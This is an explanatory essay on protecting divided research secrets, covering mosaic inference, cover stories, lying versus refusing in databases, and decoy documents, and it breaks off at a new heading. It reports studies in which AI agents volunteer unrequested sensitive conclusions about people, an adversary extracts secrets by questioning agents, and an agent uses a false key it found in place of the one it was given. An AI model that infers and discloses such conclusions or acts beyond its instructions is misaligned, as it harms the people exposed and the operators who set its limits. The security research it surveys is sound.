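# Decoys, chaff and canary traps as defences against piecing together divided research secrets

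## How a divided secret is pieced together

Compartmentalisation divides a secret so that nobody who works on it has to know all of it. Each part forms a compartment, a set of information open only to the people or AI agents who cannot do their work without it. This rule is called need-to-know, and rank and a clean record are not enough to meet it. Intelligence services divide secrets this way, and so do companies that own a valuable technique, meaning a method, recipe or design insight whose worth depends on rivals not having it.

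Someone who sees several parts of a divided secret, or traces of them, may infer the rest. Some defenders therefore not only withhold information but also add false or altered information, such as cover stories, decoy documents or individually marked copies. Whether these additions help depends on how the person infers the missing parts.

AI laboratories have a growing number of techniques to protect. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an unpublished insight can let its owner train a powerful model with fewer resources or give a model new abilities. The paper says the security of such insights is probably more neglected than the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends dividing one part of the work into compartments. One team would build the filter that removes spam from training data and another the filter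 that catches steganography (messages hidden inside ordinary-looking content), so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. A footnote adds that compartments have downsides.

Among people, compartments depend on policy and custom. A bank tells its advisers not to talk to its traders, then trains and monitors its staff and punishes violations. For AI agents, code can enforce the limit. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) treats this as a difference in kind, because an agent without access to a document cannot consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives. However, the document's contents can still reach the agent by other routes.

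### The clues that withholding leaves

Suppose a laboratory, an invented one, has found a cheaper way to train language models. Its technique has three parts:

- A data filter gives every training document a grade from 1 to 5 according to how difficult it is.
- A schedule fixes the point in training at which the model meets each grade.
- A change to the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors and so steers its learning, makes errors on hard documents count for little at first and for more later.

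The three parts of the secret save little separately, but together they cut the computing bill by a third. The laboratory gives each part to a separate team. The schedule team handles documents labelled with numbers but never learns what the numbers mean. The loss team sees a weight that depends on an unexplained label. The filter team does not know that anyone uses its grades to order documents. All three teams use the same AI model as a research assistant.

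The laboratory has locked up the contents of each compartment but left clues to them in view. Anyone on the shared drive can see that one locked folder is called "ladder". The budget shows that the filter team pays to run a language model over every document, which is far more than removing junk would need. An internal table lists the new model's score beside its computing bill, but not the method that produced the score. The training report describes the hardware and data sources in detail but leaves out the order in which the model saw its documents, which such reports usually include.

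Sometimes the existence of a file is a clue. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) studies attacks in which someone questions a chatbot to find out whether a particular document is in the database behind it. It points out that confirmation alone can reveal something confidential if the document is a certain patient's record, a contract or an internal compliance file.

Mosaic inference is the working out of a withheld secret by combining pieces that reveal little on their own. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to intelligence analysis, where unclassified pieces can add up to classified information. It defines mosaic inference as reaching a sensitive conclusion that no single source is enough to support, but some combination of two or more sources is. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives an example. Someone posts an acceptance email from a security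 conference, with the identifying details masked, and calls it their first paper. In another post, the same person praises the food near campus and shows a city. The conference publishes its list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations. Each item is harmless alone, but someone who reads them together can narrow down who the poster is.

### Putting numbers on a clue

Reasoning of this kind is inference to the best explanation. A wet lawn suggests rain, as Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) put it in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, but on a dry day with a sprinkler nearby the sprinkler is the likelier cause. Bayes' rule makes the weighing exact, and its handiest form uses odds:

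odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a clue is under one explanation than under another. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the first explanation.

Suppose a member of the schedule team wonders what the numbers on her documents mean. They might stand for topic, source, quality, length or difficulty. She gives difficulty a one in ten chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then notices three things.

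| Clue | Chance of seeing it if the grades mean difficulty | Chance if they mean something else | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "difficulty" after this clue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder called "ladder" | 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% |
| A language model run over every document | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| No paragraph on document order | 45% | 15% | 3 | 25% |

No single clue makes difficulty more likely than not. But the ratios multiply to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 36:9, or 4:1. She is now 80% sure of the difficulty, though nobody told her about it.

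Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent of each other under each explanation. If one manager chose the folder name and also struck out the paragraph, the two clues partly repeat each other and 36 is too high. The missing paragraph in the last row counts as evidence because most reports have one. If a laboratory left it out of every report, whether or not there was a secret, that ratio would fall to 1.

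### Four readers

An outside thief works with whatever leaves the building, including the traffic of the laboratory's own tools. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,001 research tasks, most of which made an AI agent alternate between a company's private documents and the public web. A second model then saw only the agent's web searches, in order. In the paper's example, two searches about the 2020 traffic growth of a firm called Lee's Market, followed by a search built around the figure 15%, let the second model infer that the firm's traffic had grown 15% that year. With a small model as the agent, the second model recovered private facts, in whole or in part, in 34% of tasks. After further training that rewarded only good research, the agent searched more and the figure rose to 52%. Training that also penalised leaks brought it down to 6.5%. These rates come from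 a stress test, since the companies were synthetic and the second model saw every search. On a common set of 100 tasks, the second model used for the main results found leaks in 38% of runs by the agent before its further training, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 52%. The higher rate is consistent with a better reasoner getting more out of the same clues, but Opus also judged the guesses, so part of the gap may come from more generous judging.

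A disloyal insider has legitimate access to one compartment and tries to learn what the others hold, often just by asking. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, split facts among several AI agents so that none could answer a sensitive question alone, then had an adversary question them in turn. One agent could match customer numbers to names, another could match them to purchases, and a third knew about insurance claims. Together, their answers revealed that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring his heart. When the agents' only defence was to reason step by step before replying, the adversary succeeded in over 60% of the sensitive cases. It had a correct plan of attack from the start, so this figure is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. Agents that tried to guess the questioner's aim blocked up to 97% of the harmful questions,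 but harmless questions then succeeded only 53% to 62% of the time, compared with 65% to 76% under lighter defences.

That burden falls on an uncleared colleague, someone inside the organisation, human or AI, who works in good faith but is not meant to know the secret. The woman on the schedule team is one. She may have been debugging a run that behaved oddly whenever the grade-5 documents arrived, and so would naturally have wondered what the grades meant.

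An AI agent that works across compartments is the newest kind of reader. It helps the filter team in the morning and the loss team in the afternoon. Unless the laboratory keeps those sessions strictly apart, the agent ends up with a combination of pieces that no single employee holds, without anyone having to attack or bribe it.

The uncleared colleague and the shared agent are not enemies, but they see much the same things as the insider. Any false information that the laboratory plants for a thief or a traitor can therefore mislead them too and spoil honest research.

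### What AI models make of scattered pieces

A shared assistant can hold the pieces of the secret in its weights or in its context, which is the text available to the model when it answers. The pieces enter its weights if the laboratory trains it further on all three teams' work, and they enter its context if it reads them while it works. The evidence on these two routes differs a good deal.

The classic experiment on piecing facts together in a model's weights is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether censoring a dangerous fact from training data is enough if hints of it remain scattered through other documents. The researchers replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with labels such as "City 50337". They then gave GPT-3.5 further training on statements of where each labelled city lay relative to known places,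 none of them within 2,000 kilometres. They added noise to the distances so that the model could not just match figures it had memorised. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about the food there, without seeing the training statements again or writing out its reasoning. It gave the right name 56% of the time on average across the five cities, and GPT-4 did better. In another task, the models inferred the bias of a coin after training on single flips. The researchers nonetheless called the ability unreliable, and thought the models of the time were unlikely to show it where it would matter for safety.

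Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found nearly the opposite of Treutlein and colleagues. They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on pairs of facts about invented people, for instance that one was born in 2000 and that another was born in the same year. Asked for the second person's birth year, the main model scored 5%, the rate expected from guessing among twenty possible years. Placing the two facts side by side in the training text raised this to 6%. With the same facts in the prompt, it scored between 85% and 100% on all six tasks. The two results probably conflict less than they appear to, because Treutlein and colleagues used larger models and about 5,000 statements bearing on each hidden city, whereas Hu and colleagues required a model to recall two separate facts and chain them.

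Later results are mixed. Imran and colleagues taught GPT-4o written descriptions of three fictional chatbots and later showed it sample replies. It could name the one that always answers in German but not the other two, though it was better at describing how the chatbots behave than at naming them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) and *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) both review studies by Betley and colleagues in which a model learned a habit from examples alone and could then put it into words. A model trained to take the risky option called itself risky, and one trained on insecure code could say that its code was insecure. A laboratory that trains its assistant on all three compartments therefore runs a real risk of unknown size, which is hard to monitor because the model can make the inference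 without writing it down.

Models readily combine pieces of a secret that are in their context. Qiao and colleagues gave six AI agents 1,000 harmless tasks in which the clues to a sensitive conclusion were spread across two to five sources. In one illustration, an agent preparing an expense report finds a restaurant bill, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It then tells the employee's manager that the employee may be looking for a job. The agents stated the conclusion, which no task had asked for, in 88.6% of cases. The rate rose from 79% with two sources to 93% with five. Instructions to stick to the task helped somewhat, but the lowest rate that four of the models reached with reasoning switched on was still about 70%. In 11% of the runs with reasoning on, the conclusion appeared in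 the written reasoning but not in the answer, so an agent that doesn't state a conclusion may still have reached it. The researchers designed every case so that the clues were sufficient, and they warn against reading the results as a real-world frequency.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran groups of agents through 485 business scenarios in which nobody had arranged the clues, and looked for any case in which someone could reconstruct a protected value from material that did not contain it. They made 179,098 checks, most of them on pairs of agents pooling what they knew, audited every apparent hit by hand, and confirmed none. Secrets did get out, but because agents passed them on. In the leakiest arrangement, an agent that the original task had not included received a protected value in about half the scenarios. The study covers one set of scenarios, and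 one model was behind most of the runs. Together with the result of Qiao and colleagues, it suggests that reconstruction depends on whether the clues are sufficient. That makes the laboratory's technique vulnerable, because its three parts have to fit together to work, and a reader who holds two of them can try to infer what the third must be like.

### Mislead, dilute, trace

A laboratory that has withheld all it can has three further moves, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows what each one does.

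A misleading memo might describe the grades as measures of copyright risk, or a decoy file (a false item made to be taken for a real one) might describe a filter that sorts by topic. If the schedule team believes the memo, the memo becomes a clue with a high likelihood ratio for the wrong explanation.

A defender can dilute the evidence. If there are forty locked folders, each with a suggestive name, one called "ladder" is about as likely to appear whether or not the grades mean difficulty, so its likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Chaff, which hides the true item among many false ones, works this way, as does the noise that privacy researchers add to data.

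A laboratory can also trace leaks to their source by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, or by planting a decoy that raises an alarm when someone opens it. Tracing does not change a reader's chances of piecing the secret together. It deters thieves and insiders, who have something to fear from discovery, but does nothing about a colleague or an assistant who works the secret out during ordinary work.

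## Cover stories and the logic of lying about a secret

The woman on the schedule team will eventually ask what the numbers on her documents mean. Her manager could stay silent, refuse by telling her that she is not cleared to know, or tell her that the numbers measure copyright risk. The last answer would be a cover story, a false explanation given in place of the true one for something people can observe.

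When someone asks about a secret, silence leaves the question open, and refusing to answer shows her that the answer is worth protecting. A cover story stops her looking if she believes it. Unlike these responses, a planted document doesn't depend on anyone asking. The defender leaves a false file where an intruder will come across it, and the file need not explain anything the intruder has already noticed.

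Spies use the word "cover" more broadly. *Cover in Unconventional Ops*, an article on the CIA's website, defines it as taking on an apparently legitimate status that hides intelligence officers' involvement and protects their work. If an officer poses as a shipping clerk, the pose is his cover, and what he tells a neighbour who wonders why he is out every night is a cover story.

### What a cover story has to do

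A cover story has to explain what people can already see. The laboratory's budget shows that a language model reads every training document, so a story that the documents' grades record file size would fail at once. In terms of Bayes' rule, the visible clues must be about as probable under the story as under the truth.

The cover story must also reveal nothing true about the secret. "Reading age" would explain the budget, but it is so close to difficulty that it gives most of the secret away. The story must stay consistent for as long as the secret lasts, whatever people notice later and whoever repeats it.

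Keeping a cover story consistent takes a lot of work. According to a planning note in CIA files, one unit had to decide whether the Department of Defense telephone directory should list it, under what number, and whether the directory should print the names of its commander, adjutant and personnel officer, all fictitious. All employees at the base and at Fort Meade had to know the unit's "cover legend", understand it and be able to tell it.

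A cover story sometimes needs actions to support it. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) formally models how governments keep covert actions deniable when the public can draw conclusions from circumstantial evidence. In the model, a government pairs an effective covert action with an ineffective public one, which offers another explanation of the outcome. The main illustration is PBSUCCESS, a CIA operation in Guatemala. The laboratory's equivalent would be to pay for a real copyright review of its training data. The review would be more convincing than a memo because it would involve real invoices and meetings, but the laboratory would be paying for work it did not need.

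### Electric rockets at Los Alamos

In 1943, J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the secret atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, tried to start a rumour. According to the Nuclear Museum's biography of Charlotte Serber, the laboratory's librarian, he sent her and three others to Santa Fe to act drunk and tell anyone who would listen that Los Alamos was making electric rockets. They tried the bar at La Fonda, where both townspeople and laboratory staff drank, and another bar nearby, but nobody cared. McClenahan's *Librarian Charlotte Serber Was Top Woman Leader In Los Alamos* tells much the same story and adds that they gave up.

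The rocket was a reasonable cover story that would have explained the guards and the physicists and pointed away from uranium. But nobody in those bars was asking for an explanation.

Other people were asking the question. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed a columnist's account, reproduced on the blog Nuclear Secrecy, of a "mystery city" in New Mexico. He wrote that it had 5,000 to 6,000 residents, hardly any of whom could leave without special permission, and a waterworks big enough for a city twice the size. He had evidently not got an explanation from the rumour. A cover story has to be available where people ask the question, which for the AI laboratory means in the data catalogue and from the assistant that answers questions about it.

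### The U-2

The U-2 was a CIA spy plane that flew at 60,000 feet, when most airliners flew between 10,000 and 20,000. *A Die-Hard Issue* (Haines, 1997), a study based on the CIA's own records, describes a sharp rise in reports of unidentified flying objects after U-2 test flights began in 1955. The first U-2s were silver and reflected the sun at dawn and dusk, so they looked like fiery objects from the ground. Air Force investigators matched many of the sightings to U-2 flights but told the public that the cause was natural, such as ice crystals or temperature inversions (layers of warm air lying over cold).

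This story was much better than the rocket story. People wanted an explanation, and the Air Force was already in the habit of giving this one. In July 1952 it had blamed temperature inversions for radar blips over Washington, and a civil aviation inquiry had confirmed it. A false "temperature inversion" explanation therefore looked just like a true one. The share of sightings that the Air Force counted as unexplained fell to 5.9% in 1955 and 4% in 1956. CIA officials who had worked on the spy planes later estimated that reconnaissance flights accounted for over half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s, though this is the project's own estimate, not an independent count.

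The story did not convince everyone. Leon Davidson, a chemical engineer who believed that US government activities were behind the flying saucers, wrote to the CIA. He was wrong about a good deal, but Haines remarks that he was closer to the truth than he suspected. Davidson got that far without knowing about the U-2, just by distrusting the official explanation.

Haines calls the deception "perhaps justified" but says it fueled the conspiracy theories and the cover-up controversy of the 1970s. When his study came out, Deseret News' *Government lied to public about UFO sightings, CIA admits* noted that the Air Force could instead have acknowledged the flights or said nothing. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told The Independent that the study raised questions about other possible cover-ups. The Air Force had given the same explanation both truthfully and falsely, so the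 admission cast doubt on its true explanations too.

In 1953 the CIA sponsored a scientific panel on UFOs and forbade any mention of its role. It later released only a version of the report that left the agency out. Haines says this secrecy also caused the CIA major credibility problems, so the UFO affair cannot show how much of the lost trust was due to lying and how much to secrecy in general.

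The aircraft's second cover story, that it did high-altitude weather research for the civilian agency that became NASA, ended more abruptly. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot one down, and NASA announced that a weather plane had gone astray after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. American officials assumed that the pilot was dead. On 7 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that he had the pilot alive, along with wreckage of the plane, and Washington had to admit to spying. The weather story had lasted for years because it explained the aircraft and gave away nothing true. It collapsed because the Americans did not know that the Soviets had the pilot alive.

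### The US rules on cover stories

American defence contractors work on some programmes whose very existence is secret, which the government calls unacknowledged special access programmes. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Supplement to the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual*, dated 29 May 1992, was a draft of security rules for such work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cover Stories*, an article in a newsletter critical of government secrecy, quoted its rule on cover stories. Contractors could use them to protect an unacknowledged programme from people with no need to know about it, but the stories had to be believable and could not reveal anything about the true nature of the contract. The quoted rule did not mention how long a story had to last, although the weather story had failed because it did not last long enough.

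The newsletter objected that a policy of this kind casts doubt on every public statement the Department makes. As an invented example, suppose the AI laboratory writes an explanatory memo for 90% of its ordinary labels, and describes a secret label as ordinary only by mistake, 1% of the time. A memo that gives a label an ordinary purpose then favours the ordinary explanation by 90 to 1. If the staff learn that the laboratory writes a false memo for half of its secret labels, the ratio drops to 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, even for true memos, since nobody can tell them from the false ones.

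The draft carried a notice that officials would rewrite it later in 1992. It dealt with cover stories in its list of security training topics, but that list omits them in the issued version, the Department of Defense's *DoD 5220.22-M-Sup 1* (1995). The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) has no heading for them. The practice may have continued, because the 1995 rules leave the provisions for unacknowledged work to separate contract terms.

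The 1995 rules also recognise mosaic inference, though not by that name. They define "program sensitive information" as unclassified material that does not directly describe a programme but could disclose its nature to an outsider.

The same newsletter describes two ways of keeping a secret without a false story. The National Security Agency advised its contractors to answer questions about its work with "no comment" and then tell their security officer who had asked. Some classified programmes had to keep a telephone that nobody could trace to the company. Staff answered it with "Hello" or "Good morning" and never with the company's name.

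### Two answers in one record

Database designers faced the same choice in a more exact form. A multilevel database shows each reader only what their clearance allows. Suppose an engineer adds an entry called "ladder" to the laboratory's data catalogue without knowing that a secret entry of that name exists. If the system rejects the name as taken, she learns that something is hidden there. The usual solution is to accept her entry and keep both, each labelled with the clearance it requires. Database researchers call this polyinstantiation, meaning that one thing has several records at different clearance levels.

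A designer can also create the second record on purpose, to hold a cover story:

| Entry | What it measures | Who sees this row |
|---|---|---|
| Document grade | How difficult the document is | Cleared staff |
| Document grade | Copyright risk | Everyone |

When an uncleared reader looks up the grade, the system filters out the first row and returns one ordinary-looking record with no gap. A cleared reader gets both rows and takes the one with the higher label as true.

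The false row affects other records and other people's work. If the grade supposedly measures copyright risk, the legal team's register ought to contain some of the grade-5 documents, so someone must fill that register with false entries or explain why it is empty. An uncleared colleague may also correct the false row in good faith or build a tool that reads it. The true row doesn't change when this happens, so the false account of the laboratory's affairs moves further from the true one.

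### Refusing and lying to someone who keeps asking

Even a consistent record can reveal a secret to a reader who asks several questions and combines the answers. Controlled query evaluation addresses this problem by placing a program between the reader and the database. The program logs its answers and, before giving a new one, works out what the reader could deduce from it and the earlier ones together. If the true answer would expose a secret, the program either refuses to answer or lies.

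Take an AI agent that works for the loss team and is not cleared for the rest of the technique. The laboratory wants to keep two facts from it, both true:

- A: the label on each document measures difficulty.
- B: the label decides when the model sees the document.

The simplest kind of refusal doesn't protect a secret. Suppose the program refuses to answer only when the true answer would reveal the secret. If the secret is A and the agent asks whether A is true, the program says "no" when A is false and refuses when A is true, so the agent can read every refusal as a "yes".

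The program has to refuse whenever either possible answer would expose a secret, whatever the truth is. It then refuses to answer questions about A even when A is false, so the agent learns nothing from the refusal. But it also withholds harmless answers.

Lying seems to avoid this drawback, but a program that judges each question separately can be caught. If the agent asks about A and then about B, the program answers "no" both times. If the agent then asks whether at least one of them is true, the program will say "yes", since that answer does not give away either secret in particular. The three answers cannot all be true, so the agent now knows that the program lies.

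A program that checks its log would detect the contradiction and lie a third time. It has problems if the agent asks the combined question first. The table shows the answers in that order under three policies.

| Question | Truth | Refuse if either answer would expose a secret | Lie to protect A and B separately | Lie to protect "A or B" as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A or B true? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
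| Is A true? | Yes | Refuses | No safe answer: "yes" exposes A, "no" exposes B | No |
| Is B true? | Yes | Refuses | | No |

Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian concluded in *Foundations of Secure Deductive Databases* (1995) that a system that relies on lies must protect the disjunction of its secrets, the statement that at least one of them is true. This ensures that it always has a safe answer. Suppose the log does not yet imply the disjunction, and the agent asks a new question. If the log would imply the disjunction after either "yes" or "no", it must have implied it already, because one of the two answers is true. So at least one answer is safe. This argument fails if the system protects each secret separately, because "yes" can expose one secret and "no" the other, as in the fourth column.

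Biskup and Bonatti compared the two approaches in *Lying Versus Refusal for Known Potential Secrets* (2001) and later combined them. Their combined program lies when only the truth would expose a secret, and refuses when either the truth or the lie would expose one. This lets it protect A and B separately. It would refuse to answer the table's second question, and the agent would learn nothing from the refusal because the program would refuse whether A was true or false.

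These guarantees depend on the program having a record of everything the reader knows. The log doesn't contain the folder called "ladder" or the budget. The woman on the schedule team already knows B because her job is ordering documents by grade, so she would immediately recognize a denial of "A or B" as a lie.

The guarantees also fail if the program keeps a separate log for each agent and the agents share their answers. Suppose one agent asks whether the label measures difficulty or length, and the program truthfully answers "yes". Another asks whether it measures length, and the program truthfully answers "no". Each answer is harmless on its own, but together they reveal that the label measures difficulty. A common log would prevent this, though one agent's questions would then affect what another could learn.

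The reader may also know that the program lies and which facts it protects. A program that protects "A or B" answers "no" to A whether A is true or false. The likelihood ratio of that answer is exactly 1 for this reader, so the lie is no better than a refusal and misleads only readers who trust the system.

### The case for an honest system

Sandhu and Jajodia argued for refusal in *Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets* (1991). They proposed that a field show uncleared readers the value "restricted" when its true value is secret. The reader learns that some data is off limits to her, but the data she does get is true, so she can act on it.

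The label "restricted", however, reveals that something is being hidden. For an unacknowledged programme, whose existence is the secret, the label gives the secret away. Sandhu and Jajodia also recognised the need for false values. Their *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories* (1992) describes a scheme that allows a second, false value only where a cleared user explicitly asks for one.

An organisation can make its silence less revealing by restricting dull information along with secret information. The US Air Force did this for spy satellites in 1961 under a plan called RAINCOAT, according to a chronology from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the satellites. The plan controlled information about all military space activity to cover the reconnaissance flights. It also replaced project nicknames with arbitrary numbers and kept launches from being linked to missions. Silence about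 any one launch then gave away very little.

Suppose the loss team's agent is investigating why its run becomes unstable when grade-5 documents arrive, and it asks what the label measures. The laboratory can answer "copyright risk". That explains the cost of grading, but the agent can see in its own code that the weight on grade-5 documents rises during training, which copyright risk doesn't explain. If the agent believes the answer anyway, it may sensibly recommend deleting the grade-5 documents as a legal hazard, which would remove the hardest material from the run.

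If the answer is "restricted", the agent knows which information it lacks. It can pass the problem to a cleared person, who can tell it to hold the weight down for longer without explaining why. But if the laboratory restricts only valuable secrets, the word reveals which secrets are valuable. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to restrict the meaning of most internal labels, and its cleared staff would be interrupted more often.

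Refusing to answer an uncleared colleague, human or AI, is usually better than lying. The lie does most harm to the people who would have respected a refusal, and it is hard to keep up in front of someone who works with the evidence every day. Cover stories are easier to justify where the laboratory cannot refuse without exposing the secret, for example when an invoice to an outside supplier has to name some purpose for the work.

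## Decoy documents that mislead or raise an alarm

The AI laboratory could put a file called "Document order, final results" in a folder that none of its staff need, and set up software to send an alert when someone opens it. Alternatively, the file could hold a plausible but false training recipe, in the hope that a thief wastes a year on it.

A decoy meant to raise an alarm works once someone opens it, so its pages could be blank. One meant to mislead has to convince whoever reads it, but it works even if the laboratory never finds out about the theft.

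In the 1980s, Clifford Stoll used decoy documents both to mislead a hacker and to raise an alarm. The hacker was breaking into the computers Stoll ran at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. According to *Deception for Cyber Defence* (Liebowitz, Nepal and colleagues, 2022), Stoll needed to keep him online long enough to trace the call, so he wrote letters and documents about an invented project linked to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues) reports that he also attached alarms to the files. The trail led to Markus Hess, a West German who was selling information to the KGB.

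### Designing an alarm decoy

Bowen and colleagues wanted to catch insiders. They distinguished masqueraders, who use someone else's account, from traitors, who use their own. Their system produced tax forms, receipts and similar documents containing false logins, and they listed the properties that a good decoy should have:

- **Believable.** Show an intruder one decoy and one real document, and ask which is real. If the decoy is perfect, the intruder is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.
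- **Enticing.** The decoy attracts the intruder as strongly as the documents they came for.
- **Conspicuous.** The intruder can reach it in few steps. A file on the desktop takes none.
- **Detectable.** Opening, copying or using it sets off an alert.
- **Varied.** An intruder who has identified many decoys still can't spot the next one. If the same sentence appears in a hundred decoys, one search finds them all.
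- **Non-interfering.** Honest users find their real documents as easily as before.
- **Recognisable to its owner.** The owner can always tell the decoy from a real document.

The first and last properties are in tension. Given the same pair of documents, the owner must always pick the real one and the intruder must do no better than chance, so the owner has to know something that the intruder doesn't. On a personal laptop, the owner can rely on memory. Nobody remembers every file on the laboratory's shared drive, so decoys there would need a hidden mark that only authorised people can check, using a secret key. Bowen and colleagues compared this to encryption, where an attacker may know the method and still fail without the key. They described building a decoy scheme with the same property as an open problem.

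Each decoy document also contained several alarms, in case one failed. One was a beacon, a piece of code that contacts a server when someone opens the file. It worked in most tests with Microsoft Word but failed in the one test with each of Google Docs and OpenOffice. The documents also contained false logins, which don't depend on the software because the alert comes when someone tries to use them.

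The researchers tested the false logins by posting usernames and passwords for their own machines on web forums. Twenty people logged in during the first week, and five of them set off an alarm, mostly by trying passwords they had found in the decoys. Some of the other fifteen were probably just curious, so the catch rate among real thieves is unknown. The researchers admitted they had no good way to test the system on traitors.

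### Two trials with people

*Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012), a thesis from the same research group, measured how often decoys detected intruders and how often the decoys' owners triggered them.

The owners were 52 computer science students, who each planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys on their own computers and then used the computers normally for about a week. Ben Salem told them to give the decoys names they would recognise. One student called a file TaxReturnSylvia.pdf because he knew nobody named Sylvia.

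Forty volunteers acted as masqueraders, searching a lab computer with over 100,000 files for information they could use for financial gain. They didn't know it held decoys, which Ben Salem had put in the places the students chose most often.

| Decoys on the computer | Accidental touches by 13 owners in about a week | Touches by 10 intruders | Average time before an intruder touched one |
|---|---|---|---|
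| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

All 40 intruders touched at least one decoy within ten minutes, and 27 did so within two. If each intruder had a 10% chance of avoiding every decoy for ten minutes, the chance of catching all 40 would be about 1.5% (0.9^40). Ben Salem therefore concluded that the true detection rate was very probably at least 90%, though this applies only to people who don't suspect a trap.

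Going from 20 decoys to 40 didn't catch intruders any sooner, but it quadrupled the accidental touches by owners. Ben Salem recommended 20. Placement also mattered. In one location, 28 intruders touched the decoy and no owner touched it by accident, while decoys in some other places caught only owners. The Downloads folder was a poor choice because people use it constantly. So was My Music, probably because media players open every file in it to look for songs, including decoys the owner may know are false.

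The thesis also tested whether touching decoys was a sign of bad intent. With 30 decoys on the computer, volunteers told to steal touched nine on average, while those given a harmless or neutral reason to be there touched almost none.

### Decoys made and run by language models

Liebowitz and colleagues argued in 2022 that the cost of making realistic decoys by hand had held the method back. They were already using machine learning to write false wiki pages and software projects. The false code did not have to run, only look real at a glance. *Using Large Language Models to Generate Authentic Multi-agent Knowledge Work Datasets* (2024) reports that people rated 53% of the office documents written by an early, fairly small language model as authentic, compared with only 74% of real ones. That result is old for such a fast-moving field.

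Tailoring decoys to an organisation also helps. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a program that generates false passwords and access keys containing the organisation's own domain, service names and database addresses. These scored 0.71 for how well they fit the organisation, compared with 0.40 for generic templates. The program was not a language model, and the paper's 100% "human acceptance" rate was calculated with a formula, without human judges.

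Language models can also run a decoy while the attacker is using it. In a honeypot, which is a whole decoy computer, a model can invent the replies to whatever the attacker types. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) describes a honeypot that used about 4,900 tokens (word fragments) and four model calls per session, after its developers had cut it from 13,100 tokens and ten calls. According to the summary in *Say Shibboleth* (2026), AgentSnare adds false files during an attack, choosing them based on what the attacker has done so far. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads an application's source code and plans decoys to suit it. The system then sends anyone it identifies as an attacker to an isolated copy, where their attacks do no harm.

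Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI-run decoys in *SoK* and found only incremental progress in real deployments. Most attacks on the open internet come from simple scripts that don't need such expensive decoys, and skilled people still see through them. Bridges and colleagues thought the best target would be another AI agent.

AI attackers behave differently from people. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a test by the security company Horizon3.ai in which human testers took the bait about 37% of the time. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites a finding by Prinos and colleagues that AI agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. However, *Say Shibboleth* reports that an AI hacking tool correctly identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19% without that description.

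Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested what decoys add once a defender has fixed the real weakness. A small model attacked a service that had a page leaking the real access key, and it stole the records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi removed the page, the model failed in all 20. When he put a false key on the page instead, it also failed in all 20, but in 19 of them it used the false key and the system locked it out. The decoy detected the attacker but prevented no more thefts than removing the page did. In an earlier run, the attacker ignored decoys placed beside the real leak and went directly to the leak.

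An AI agent doing legitimate work also used a decoy in one of Ghifiardi's group runs. It had the correct key in its instructions but chose a false key it had found, and was locked out. In another run with a different model, the honest agent saw the false key and left it alone. These are single runs with small models, but they undermine the assumption behind every alarm decoy that honest users have no reason to touch it. An AI agent may read whatever its search returns, much as the media player did.

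*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes having AI agents investigate the alerts as well. It notes that this creates a new risk, because attackers can write to a decoy and whatever they leave there reaches the investigating agent.

### Why the alarm stays silent during mosaic inference

The woman on the schedule team worked out what the grades probably meant without opening the "ladder" folder. A decoy in that folder or anywhere else would not have raised an alarm, because she read only what her job allowed.

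Ben Salem explains that insiders are harder to catch than masqueraders because they have legitimate access. Opening any decoy is evidence of an attack by a masquerader, who shouldn't be on the computer at all, but it proves little about an insider until they take the information out or use it. Mosaic inference often doesn't produce even that evidence. The schedule team member, for example, has copied nothing and has no stolen password to try.

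An alarm could catch her if she looked for confirmation. Having guessed the secret, she might open a file called "difficulty schedule" outside her compartment. But the alert would come after she had worked out the secret, and it would miss anyone satisfied with a strong suspicion. The shared AI assistant wouldn't need to look for confirmation either.

Alarm decoys remain useful against a thief who has to search for the pieces, because they can shorten the time the thief has to collect them. To affect what someone concludes from the pieces, the laboratory would have to put false information where that person will read it.

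### Flawed technology for Soviet buyers

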